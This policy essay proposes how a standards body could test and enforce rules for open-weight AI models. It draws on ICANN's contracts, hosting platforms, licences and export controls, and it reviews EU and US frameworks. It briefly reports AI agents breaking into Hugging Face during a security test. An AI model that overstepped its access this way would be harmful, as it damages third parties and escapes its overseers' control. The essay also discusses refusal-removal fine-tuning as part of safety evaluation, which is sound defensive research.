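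The verdict could also depend on how the company tests the comparison model. Suppose the marginal-risk rule allows an increase of less than ten points over the best model anyone can already download. That model scores 50 if the company only removes its refusals, and 59 if the company gives it the same expensive retraining as the new model. The new model scores 61, so it is 11 points higher in the first case and two points higher in the second, and passes only the second comparison. Wallace and colleagues compared a retrained model with others that they had not retrained. That was cautious when OpenAI was judging its own release, but as a general rule it would hold back models that add almost no risk.

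### What a standards body could settle now

Most of this disagreement comes from choices that testers make separately and do not always report. A standards body could standardize many of these choices without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

| Part of the test | What the body could settle now | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Testers examine the exact file that the developer will publish. | Whether a small later change requires a new test |
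| Conditions | Testers score the model as released, without refusals, with documents, and after retraining with documents. | Which other modifications matter |
| Budget | Testers report scores at several levels of spending, in money and computing time. | Which level of spending the limit applies to |
| Comparison models | Testers treat downloadable competitors the same way, or say that they did not. | How to compare closed models, which outsiders usually cannot retrain freely |
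| Tester | Someone who built neither the model nor its safeguards repeats the tests that decide the result. | Who pays |
| Report | It includes error ranges, failed attempts, and what the developer filtered from the training data. | How well a score predicts real harm |

Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, so their numbers do not quite match those in the model card. Requiring tests on the exact file to be released would remove this source of mismatch. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixed versions and attack procedures that others can repeat. It also recommends that testers acknowledge how much less they can see of a closed model than of an open one.

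Reporting scores at several budgets would resolve much of the dispute between the university and the company. Both Wallace and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues already plot their models' scores as retraining goes on, so the extra work is modest. Different governments could then use the same report, each choosing the budget that matches the attackers it worries about.

A low score can mean that a model is harmless or that the tester is not very good. The body could check testers' skill with models that are already public. A laboratory would have to get close to an agreed score on a reference model, such as gpt-oss, for which OpenAI has published results, before its verdicts counted. If several laboratories fell well short of OpenAI's figures, that would also show how much those figures depend on OpenAI's unusually good training methods.

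Publishing everything would help attackers as well as testers. Wallace and colleagues described their method only in outline and did not release the retrained weights. Test questions also need protection, because they may have been in a model's training data. For one biology test, OpenAI had scientists write out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves but that were not online. In the hacking tests, it blocked websites that contained solutions. A standards body could publish the conditions and the form of the report, and let approved laboratories share the detailed methods and questions privately. Outsiders would then have to trust those laboratories, which is another reason to use more than one.

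### Lighter tests for smaller developers

Few open-weight developers do even part of this testing. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their criteria, and most met none. They argue that most testing methods assume a closed release, and propose ones suited to open weights. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model except gpt-oss whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it for harm. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Meta generally publishes no figures for dangerous capabilities in its Llama models.

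Some of the developers in the review are large companies that could afford much more. For a small developer, the full test could cost more than training the model. Training a model like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost roughly $50,000, assuming chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost $3 an hour. A test that gives the attacker a $1 million budget would cost 20 times as much. Requiring that test of every developer would push out universities and volunteer groups, whose models are mostly too weak to help a criminal.

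*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging such a requirement by whether the test provides meaningful information about the risk and whether the burden is proportionate. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary by a company whose chief executive is a co-author of the paper, counts computing, developers' time and delays to a release as part of the burden. Officials from the European Commission's AI Office also helped to write the paper, according to the Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), so its reasoning may influence how the Commission applies the AI Act.

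The best evidence for lighter tests comes from the gpt-oss study. Most of the model's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and letting it browse the web, and the expensive specialist training added less. A lighter test could therefore catch much of what the full one would. The safety gap is also narrower in small models, although a small model trained on a stronger one's answers might be an exception. But a lighter test that left the refusals in place would be nearly worthless, because a dangerous model that refuses everything would pass it.

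The body could therefore require two steps. Every developer would test its model without refusals and with documents available, and only models that scored close to the limit would face the full test. In the invented example, "close" might mean within 25 points, which is the 15-point margin plus ten points for what expensive retraining might add. The filtered model scored 54 in the first test, so it would go on to the full test, where it would fail. A model that scored 40 could be published after the first test. One study of one model is weak evidence for the ten points, so the body should revise the number as it collects results from full tests.

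Tse and colleagues would instead base the decision on how far a model trails the closed frontier. A measured score is a safer trigger than distance from the frontier, since a small model trained mainly on biology could be strong in that field and mediocre at everything else. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues.

*Apertus*, a Swiss family of open models, suggests that it is practical to test a model with its refusals removed before release. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes testing the release candidates by hand, with and without their refusals, for uses such as weapons and disinformation. The testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, which matters because safeguards may be weaker in less common languages. The developers also gave early access to a security company and two government bodies,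 one of which, Spiez Lab, examined what the models could do with chemical, biological and nuclear material. A developer in a country without such a laboratory would need to find one abroad.

People who adapt published models are an even larger group, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of their versions. Casper and colleagues list testing models on that scale as an unsolved problem. Most of these versions may not need their own test. If the original developer has already shown what an attacker could do with $500,000, a hospital that spends $2,000 training the model to write medical notes is unlikely to make it more dangerous than the developer's test showed. Anyone who spends more than the tested budget, or trains the model on the kind of material the original developer filtered out, should still have to test their version.

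## Making the rule binding

Common tests and limits don't protect people if developers can ignore them. If a tester finds that a model is too dangerous to publish, somebody needs the power to stop the release or at least slow the spread of copies. The IETF and W3C have no such power. ICANN does in its own field, because a company that breaks ICANN's rules can lose the right to deal in domain names.

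### How ICANN's contracts work

When someone types example.com into a browser, a server finds the machine that holds the site. It starts with the root zone, a short list of every domain ending, such as .com, and the servers that keep the records for it. The root zone points to the .com registry, whose records point to the servers for example.com. If an ending is missing from the root zone, almost nobody can reach an address that uses it.

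A company that wants to run a general ending therefore needs a registry agreement with ICANN. The agreement requires it to sell names only through ICANN-accredited registrars. Those registrars have their own contract with ICANN and must include certain terms in their customer agreements. ICANN explains that a consensus policy can change the contracts of both registries and registrars. A new policy can even bind people who bought a domain name and have never heard of ICANN.

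The companies had promised to follow rules that nobody had written yet. *ICANN's Picket Fence* (2019), a set of slides on the history of the contracts, explains why they agreed. In 1998 Network Solutions was both the registry and the only registrar for .com, .net and .org, and in 1999 it negotiated new terms with ICANN and the US Commerce Department. ICANN wanted to be able to change the rules as problems appeared, while companies wanted to know what they were signing. They agreed that ICANN could impose new duties, but only on listed subjects and after a fixed procedure.

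People at ICANN call this boundary the picket fence. It includes matters that need a uniform solution to keep the domain name system working, and disputes over who may hold a name. Registries' fees to ICANN and the terms for renewing or ending their contracts are outside it. ICANN also agreed in 1999 to cover Network Solutions' losses if anyone sued the company solely for complying with a policy that ICANN adopted after the company signed.

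### Disputes over names

In the 1990s, people registered the names of well-known companies as domain names and offered to sell them to the companies at a high price. A trademark owner could sue, but lawsuits were slow and the holder of the domain name might live on another continent. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, held a long consultation. According to ICANN's *Uniform Dispute Resolution Policy for gTLD Registrars*, 1,358 people from 74 countries signed up for its announcements. WIPO recommended a uniform procedure for these disputes in April 1999, and ICANN's board adopted one in August.

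The policy binds domain name holders because, as CircleID notes, their registration agreements incorporate it. A trademark owner complains to an approved body such as WIPO and has to prove that the name is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. If the complaint succeeds, the registrar cancels the name or transfers it to the trademark owner, unless the holder goes to court within ten business days. Nobody has to find the holder or get his cooperation, because the change is made in the registry's records.

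Several trademark owners wanted the procedure to cover more disputes, and non-commercial groups wanted it to cover fewer. ICANN's *Second Staff Report on Implementation Documents for the Uniform Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999), which responds to 91 public comments, recommended leaving the scope alone for the time being. The procedure would handle only cybersquatting and similar bad-faith registrations, and two companies with long-standing rights to the same name would have to go to court. The staff called this "a feature of the policy, not a flaw". It also helped that about twenty registrars had already drafted a voluntary policy, so many of the companies that had to apply the rule wanted one.

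The procedure has been used heavily ever since, and WIPO has resolved over 80,000 cases in 25 years. Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026) reports that WIPO handled 6,282 cases in 2025, slightly more than in 2023 or 2024. In one recent case, someone had used the disputed name in a fraud that nearly diverted $800,000 to a false bank account.

Revising the policy has been harder than adopting it. In 1999 ICANN's staff expected to suggest refinements to the board the following year, but in January 2026 WIPO was still describing ICANN's review of the policy as "long-anticipated". Although a narrow rule is easier to pass, people content with it have little reason to reopen it.

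### WHOIS and European privacy law

ICANN's contracts also required registrars to publish who had registered each domain name, with a postal address, an email address and a telephone number. This public directory, called WHOIS, was useful to the police, security researchers and trademark lawyers, but also to spammers.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took full effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. ICANN's contracts required registrars to publish their customers' home addresses, and doing so for European customers now risked a fine. ICANN had been consulting registrars, governments and European data protection authorities for about a year, according to its *Temporary Specification for gTLD Registration Data* (2018). ICANN's board adopted this document on 17 May as an emergency change to the contracts. Registrars still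 had to collect the data, but they could hide most personal details from the public and had to consider requests from people with a legitimate reason to see them.

Domain Incite reported that ICANN had never used this emergency power before. The board had to renew the rule every 90 days and could keep it for at most a year. It also had to start the ordinary policy process at once, according to the GNSO Council's *Expedited Policy Development Process Initiation Request* (2018). The GNSO is the ICANN organisation that drafts policy for general domain endings.

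According to ICANN, its board adopted a permanent policy on registration data on schedule, on 15 May 2019, just as the emergency rule expired. But ICANN did not issue the detailed requirements until February 2024, and they became mandatory only on 21 August 2025. An interim policy kept the emergency arrangements going until then, so a rule that was supposed to last at most a year stayed in force, in substance, for more than seven.

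Deciding who may see the hidden data has taken even longer. The GNSO's drafting group proposed a central system for handling requests, and in January 2022 ICANN's staff finished a study of how to build it. They estimated that it would cost $14 million to $107 million a year to run, depending on how many people used it. The board then paused its decision while ICANN tried a simpler request service that registrars could choose to join. The trial ran from November 2023 to November 2025.

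The committee overseeing the trial advised the board not to adopt the 18 recommendations for the original system, the council's chair told the board (Payne, 2026, *GNSO Council Dialogue with ICANN Board*). The board declined them in March 2026 and asked for further policy work, according to CADE's *ICANN approves governance updates and key operational decisions* (2026). ICANN's committee of governments (GAC) had worried that rejecting the whole package would put every part of it in doubt, according to its briefing for the June 2026 meeting. By then a new team was working on replacement recommendations, and the trial service was running on an extension of up to two years. OpenSRS, which serves companies that resell domain names, wants any permanent system to be voluntary for registrars and paid for by the people who request data.

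Registrars urgently needed permission to hide the data, and they got it in time. After that, a disclosure system could only cost them money, so they had little reason to hurry. An emergency rule for AI would probably have the same effect. A temporary ban on publishing models with a certain hacking ability would leave closed developers with no reason to settle the permanent rule quickly, and a temporary exemption from a duty would do the same to the open-weight developers who received it. The body could reduce the problem by announcing in advance an outcome that both sides want to avoid, to take effect if the temporary rule expires without agreement.

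### The 2024 amendments on abuse

ICANN can also change its contracts by negotiating amendments, which take effect for all registries or all registrars if enough of them agree. It used this route to deal with domain names registered for fraud. The older contracts required registrars to receive and investigate complaints, but did not clearly require them to act against a fraudulent name. In 2023 ICANN's staff and the companies agreed on stronger wording and put it to a vote.

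Approval required a majority of registries, and those in favour also had to account for two-thirds of the fees that registries paid to ICANN. ICANN weighted registrars' votes largely by the number of domain names they managed. These rules prevented small companies from outvoting the large ones that would do most of the work, and prevented a few large companies from imposing the change on everyone else. Both amendments passed and took effect on 5 April 2024.

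The definition of abuse covers only malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to false websites) and spam that delivers any of these. It excludes copyright infringement, hate speech and the sale of counterfeit goods. Governments and trademark owners had wanted action against more kinds of harm, but registrars didn't want to judge what people say on websites, and ICANN's bylaws forbid it to regulate content. By contrast, nobody in the industry defends phishing, and an engineer can usually check whether a page imitates a bank's.

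When a registrar has evidence it can act on, it must promptly do what is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt the abuse. The contract does not always require it to suspend the domain name. If criminals have broken into a bakery's website and added a phishing page, suspending the name would also take the bakery's own pages offline, so the registrar might contact the owner or the hosting company instead.

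In the first six months ICANN opened nearly 200 investigations under the new terms. As a result, registrars and registries suspended more than 2,700 domain names. In July 2024 ICANN formally notified the operator of .top, an ending popular with phishers, that it was in breach of its contract. These figures show that companies respond when their contract is at stake, but not that phishing fell overall, because a criminal can register another name in minutes, perhaps under a country ending that ICANN's contracts do not cover. According to OpenSRS, abuse was still on the agenda at ICANN's June 2026 meeting in Seville.

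### Hosting platforms

A registry can make a domain name stop working everywhere, but a hosting platform can't disable copies of a model that people have already downloaded. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them as a torrent, which lets users share files directly between their computers. After that, no host could have withdrawn the model.

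A body that wants to enforce a rule on published weights therefore has to look for parties that copies of a model pass through. Tse and colleagues say the main levers left after publication are hosting platforms and the companies that run models for others. They name Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese platform ModelScope as places for oversight. A platform can refuse an upload, require users to identify themselves, attach a warning or delete a file.

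Most open-weight developers need hosting platforms to reach users, although a determined one can put the file on a server in another country. Platforms can enforce the rule more effectively before a release than after it. Refusing to publish a file that has not yet spread may keep most people from getting it for months, whereas deleting one that thousands of people have saved mainly inconveniences people who look for it later.

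### Licences that disappear from the chain

Domain registrars pass ICANN's terms on to their customers by contract, and a model licence could in theory pass on safety rules in the same way. Many developers choose licences without such rules. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the widely used Apache 2.0 licence leaves no legal room for limits on use, because it grants broad rights without such conditions. Of the models in that study, 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and another 3.4%, from Google's Gemma family, had a separate use policy.

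Even when a developer writes such rules, they soon stop appearing in the licences of models derived from the original. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used data on all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 to work out which models were derived from which others. They found 1,916 original models with restrictions on harmful uses and 133,812 descendants within ten steps, where a step might be fine-tuning, merging two models or compressing one to run on a smaller computer. At each step they checked whether the licence still showed a restriction.

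The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. On Xu and colleagues' fitted curve, about 59% still show one after one step, 35% after two and 12% after four. They also found that, at seven steps, an outsider could use public information to determine the terms for only 9% of models, mostly because uploaders had stated no licence or an ancestor's licence was missing.

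The restrictions may still be legally binding, as Xu and colleagues stress. Their study measures what outsiders can see, not how often people misuse the models. But a company can't obey terms it doesn't know, and a developer who sues has to show which model the defendant started from.

Xu and colleagues compared the models with PyPI, the main library of shared Python programs, starting from programs whose licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Licences further down the chain became less strict over the first two steps, then levelled off. A Python program lists the other programs it needs in a form that software can read, because it will not run without them, whereas a fine-tuned model runs without any record of where it came from.

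A platform could require such a record. Xu and colleagues simulated three rules for models that state no licence. Two made a model inherit its ancestors' terms, and these had no effect on the seven-step limit until the platform enforced them on more than half of the models concerned. Many models have no ancestor with a stated licence, so they have nothing to inherit. The third rule required every model to have a declared licence, and treated a model as restricted if it had nothing to inherit. This rule began to help when the platform enforced it on only a quarter of the models, and at three-quarters the average limit rose to about 20 steps, although the results varied widely.

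The third rule works partly by assuming restrictions that the original developers may never have intended, which is unfair to a volunteer who forgot to fill in a form. A body could apply it only to descendants of models above the safety threshold, where a mistaken restriction is easier to justify. Uploaders could also lie in their declarations. Platforms could check some declarations with techniques that Tse and colleagues describe for inferring which published model a variant came from, though people can defeat these techniques with some effort.

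### Cloud providers and chips

The largest models need expensive hardware, which many people rent. A cloud company could check its customers' identities, refuse to run certain models, or ask questions when a new customer wants hundreds of chips to retrain a model. These measures would hinder the million-dollar attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss test. They would do little about the $100 attack on the models in *Deep Ignorance*, because it would look like thousands of ordinary jobs. If cloud companies inspected everything their customers ran, hospitals and law firms would lose much of the privacy that makes open-weight models attractive to them.

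*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues for building controls into chips. It compares published weights to encryption software, which spread despite government restrictions, rather than to uranium centrifuges, which are large physical objects that inspectors can count. Chips are physical too, so governments could build a check into them. In principle, this would reach even someone running a model at home, whom no other means of enforcement reaches. But new chips would take years to replace the old ones, and a government could use the same mechanism to silence its critics. The paper therefore proposes requiring several countries to agree before anyone activates a control, along with public logs, independent audits and an expiry date.

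It also proposes legal liability for companies that distribute open-weight models commercially, in proportion to the harm they could have foreseen. This could be done sooner and would give hosts a financial reason to follow a safety standard.

### Export controls

Governments can also apply export controls to models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that covered the weights of some advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong essay, points out that the rule excluded published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

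The United States first used export controls against particular models on 12 June 2026. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a possible way around the models' protections against hacking. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The next day the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence with almost no conditions and advertised it as a model any company could run regardless of borders.

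The government lifted the control nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. This overstates the similarity, since GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best closed models at hacking. The control did secure new safeguards, but only from Anthropic, the developer that already had the most control over its model, and customers everywhere lost access in the meantime.

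Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they apply before publication or to something else that attackers need. Just Security warns that export controls on the models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse.

A government can also pressure the hosts. In September 2026, Lawfare reported that the Trump administration was considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Such an order would cover the American sites and cloud companies that many businesses rely on, but not ModelScope. It would also treat a harmless Chinese translation model the same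 as a dangerous one. A rule based on tested risk would be fairer and would give foreign developers a reason to improve their safeguards.

| Lever | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting platforms | Developers who want an audience, and casual users | People who already have a copy, and anyone who uses torrents or a host elsewhere |
| Cloud providers | Businesses and attackers who rent many chips | People who own hardware, and attackers whose jobs are small |
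| Licences | Companies that fear a lawsuit and can find the terms | Criminals, foreign armies, and users of copies whose terms have disappeared |
| Export controls on models | Closed developers, and developers in the country before they publish | Developers abroad, domestic misusers, and anyone who has the weights |
| Controls built into chips | Eventually, almost anyone with new hardware | Owners of older chips, for years |

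Someone who rents ten chips to run a model from Hugging Face depends on two of these parties, but someone running a saved copy on a good home computer depends on none. Enforcing a rule through all of these parties would mainly make dangerous models harder to find and more expensive to run.

### Duties that depend on the role

Hosts, cloud companies and people who adapt models cannot all take on the same duties. The European Union faced a similar question with ordinary software in the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024. Open-source foundations worried that the first draft might make them guarantee the security of free software that other companies put into their products. The final law gives them a separate role, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation that provides long-term support for the development of particular open-source programs meant for commercial use, but does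 not sell them as a manufacturer would.

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer that sells a product | Assess the security risks, fix flaws throughout a stated support period, report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and check the open-source parts it uses. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. |
| Open-source steward | Have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report serious problems as far as it is involved in development. The authorities cannot fine it. |
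| Individual who contributes code to somebody else's project | None |

Most of these duties apply from December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well the arrangement works. It is still a useful precedent because it bases duties on what an organisation does with the software and does not exempt everything that is open source. An AI rule could similarly require a platform to keep records and respond to warnings, require a cloud company to identify its large customers, and place no duties on a student who fine-tunes a small model.

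But the steward's duties can be light because a manufacturer carries the full ones. If a bank buys a program that contains a free encryption library, the program's seller has to make sure the library is safe. When a criminal downloads a dangerous model, there is no manufacturer between the developer and the harm. A developer that publishes a model above the threshold should therefore have a manufacturer's duty to test it before release, even if the developer is a non-profit and charges nothing. A foundation that maintains tools for running such models could reasonably be a steward.

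### A contract for hosts

Hosting platforms are probably the closest equivalent to ICANN's registrars, since everyone who uploads a model already accepts their terms. A standards body could ask the largest platforms to sign an agreement with a "picket fence", a short list of subjects on which they would promise to follow later rules. The list could include test reports for models above the threshold, records of where a model came from, and the removal of dangerous files. It would exclude political content, prices and models below the threshold.

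The abuse amendments are a good model for the removal duty. A platform should have to remove only a narrow, clearly defined class of files, such as an above-threshold model retrained for making weapons or one with no test report. The many "uncensored" versions of weak models would not count, even though plenty of people dislike them. Platforms would then not have to judge every complaint. The duty could also include an appeal to an independent panel, modeled on the procedure for name disputes, with a deadline of days, since a small company could lose its customers if its model were wrongly removed.

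Platforms would also need a reason to sign, because the body has no equivalent of ICANN's root zone to exclude them from. A government could provide one by shielding compliant platforms from liability for models they host in good faith. ICANN's promise to Network Solutions addressed a similar concern by covering lawsuits that arose from obeying a new policy. Large customers could help too by downloading models only from platforms that have signed.

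This protection would have drawbacks. If the alternative were unlimited liability, platforms would sign anything, and they might delete legitimate models to be safe. A platform that signed but carelessly hosted a dangerous model should lose its protection, because otherwise signing would give platforms immunity for carelessness. Some uploaders would also move to platforms that had not signed. The agreement would be of little use without at least one of the large Chinese platforms, because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models and a rule that covered only American platforms would not reach their usual home market.

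## How the bodies writing AI safety rules in 2026 measure up

Hosting platforms can only promise to pass on rules that somebody has written, and several governments and groups of companies are now writing them. Each set of rules should be judged on who takes part, whether open-weight developers can comply, how disputes are resolved, where the threshold is set and what makes the rules binding. The European Union has some answer on all five points. Most of the American efforts are newer and still depend on voluntary cooperation.

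### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act only outlines the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice spells out how to meet them. The European Commission's AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to write the code. Almost 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society joined the process, which began in September 2024. The experts published three drafts, asked for written comments and decided for themselves what to change. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical measures. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late.

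Like an IETF chair, the experts did not count votes. But a participant who disagreed with their judgment could not appeal, and could only hope that the Commission would object when deciding whether to approve the code. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, also complained that model developers got separate workshops with the experts. Open-source developers could comment like anyone else, but they had no equivalent of the three seats that W3C gave their predecessors in 2001.

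Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The code therefore started without the best-known Western publisher of model weights and without the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Mistral also publishes weights, so an open-weight developer can evidently accept the terms.

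A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way, and the Commission has warned that such companies may get more requests for information. A developer that fails to get the code it wants therefore gains much less by refusing to sign than the banks hoped to gain by taking their request from the IETF to ETSI.

The Act exempts open-source developers from preparing technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on their models. They must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption ends at the Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations in training. Above it, open-weight and closed developers have the same duties, including protecting the model against theft.

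To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that restrict use once a company has a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have such a restriction, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence.

For the most capable models, the code avoids most of the duties that open-weight developers cannot perform. It asks for safeguards that suit how the developer releases the model and withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. Its examples include filtering the training data and keeping the weights private at first while access widens in stages, neither of which requires the developer to control anyone else's copy.

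The code also deals sensibly with theft, after the AI Alliance had complained about how the American draft of 2024 handled it. Developers no longer have to guard a model's weights once they publish them, and they do not have to guard a model weaker than one that people can already download. The second exemption is a marginal-risk rule, but it does little harm here because a thief gains nothing by stealing a model worse than a free one.

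The threshold is the weaker part, because the compute figure only determines which developers have the extra duties. Each signatory then defines its own risk levels, decides which are acceptable and adds a safety margin, and the AI Office reviews the result. Two developers could judge equally dangerous models differently, and an open-weight developer that set a lenient limit could release a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

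The Commission's guidelines exempt most people who adapt published models. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model just over the European threshold, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, a third is 4 × 10²⁴, which would cost about $8 million at three dollars an hour for each chip. An attacker with the million-dollar budget that OpenAI assumed in its gpt-oss test would stay well below that amount. The rule rightly spares hospitals and students, but it also means that the original developer has to anticipate in its testing what everybody else will do with the model.

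Under the guidelines, if a foreign developer clearly excludes Europe from its model's terms and a company builds the model into a European product anyway, that company takes on the developer's duties. This rule is useful because it gives regulators someone they can reach, but it doesn't cover people who run the model privately.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test models itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review them. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recall order would work on a hosted model within hours. If the weights are public, the order would make the developer and European hosts delete their copies. A developer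 with no business in Europe might ignore the fine.

The code also shows how a voluntary standard can gain force. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to follow the IETF's robots.txt specification. The IETF cannot enforce that specification, but a signatory that ignores a site's robots.txt file now has to explain itself to a regulator.

### Testing for closed models only

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to let the government preview powerful new models before their public release. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary testing framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House discussed the framework with technology companies the next day.

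Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) then reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that, according to three people familiar with the policy, the government would examine the cybersecurity risks of the top American products, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but exempt open-weight models. The White House had not yet published the text, so outsiders could not check how it defined an open model or how capable a model had to be before the government would examine it.

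If open-weight developers are exempt from the rules, it no longer matters whether they can comply, but they also have little reason to come to meetings. If the government later extends the tests to open weights, it will have designed them with companies that control their own servers. W3C's first draft patent policy came from a similarly narrow group, and W3C had to rewrite it after public protest.

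The framework is officially voluntary, but in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic restrict two models. Companies may therefore not feel free to refuse a preview, although the threat of similar controls works only on those that can switch a model off.

### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page pledge with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The pledge is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, it states that "every company is responsible for developing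 its own technology safely".

The companies promised four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
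- A committee of independent board members oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Most of this is feasible for a company that publishes weights, and Meta and Nvidia, which both do, signed the pledge. An auditor can examine a model before its release whether or not the public will be able to download it. Monitoring after release is the exception, because the developer sees only the copies it hosts. The pledge also assumes that the developer has a board of directors that can form a committee. A university consortium or a volunteer project has no such board, so a later law that copied the four layers would have to let these developers use some other independent overseer.

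The larger gap is that the four layers cover how a company supervises itself but set no level of risk at which it must hold a model back. An auditor could truthfully report that every control was working on a model that should never be made public. A company can correct that mistake if it hosts the model, but it cannot recall weights it has released, so the decision to release matters most for open-weight models, and the pledge does not cover it.

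Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the pledge "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump said companies should police themselves. The headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes the pledge as "almost like a constitution", but citizens can ask a court to enforce a constitution.

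Recent events at OpenAI, a signatory, suggest that the internal layers depend on management to act on the problems they find. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that staff had raised concerns about model security months earlier and that the company had ignored them.

The pledge might still have some unintended legal force. American consumer law prohibits deceptive business practices, so a company that advertises independent audits but does not carry them out could be breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that law, but Trump left the agency out when he listed those that would deal with misuse of AI. Even a vigorous regulator could hold companies only to what they promised, and they did not promise to withhold anything.

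### An industry body under government supervision

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious plan on 14 July 2026. It covers both open and closed models and is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private American body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. Brokers must join and fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and can change them.

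Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit their strongest models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of deploying a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

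A review before release suits open-weight models much better than a condition on deployment, because the developer still controls the weights before publishing them. After that, whoever downloads the weights deploys the model, so a deployment condition would have to bind hosting platforms and cloud providers as well as the developer.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think the form of the body matters less than details the plan leaves open. They compare companies paying for their own evaluation to firms paying the credit-rating agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. They want money from outside the industry to fund the writing of standards, while companies pay for shared testing equipment and guarantee evaluators access to their models, including those used only internally.

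Evaluators' access is a problem mainly with closed models. The company decides what evaluators may see, release by release, and makes them sign a confidentiality agreement. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can test it without permission. These tests come too late to stop the release, but the body could use them to check whether the developer's own results were honest and decide how far to trust it next time.

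Nguyen and colleagues also warn against certifying a model at one moment, since companies keep changing their systems, and would rather certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring. This advice needs adjusting for open weights, because a published file stays the same and a certificate for that exact file remains meaningful. The certificate still becomes outdated as people find better ways to retrain the model and better tools to connect it to. A body could certify the file, retest it every year with the newest attacks, and use the results to correct its safety margins for later models.

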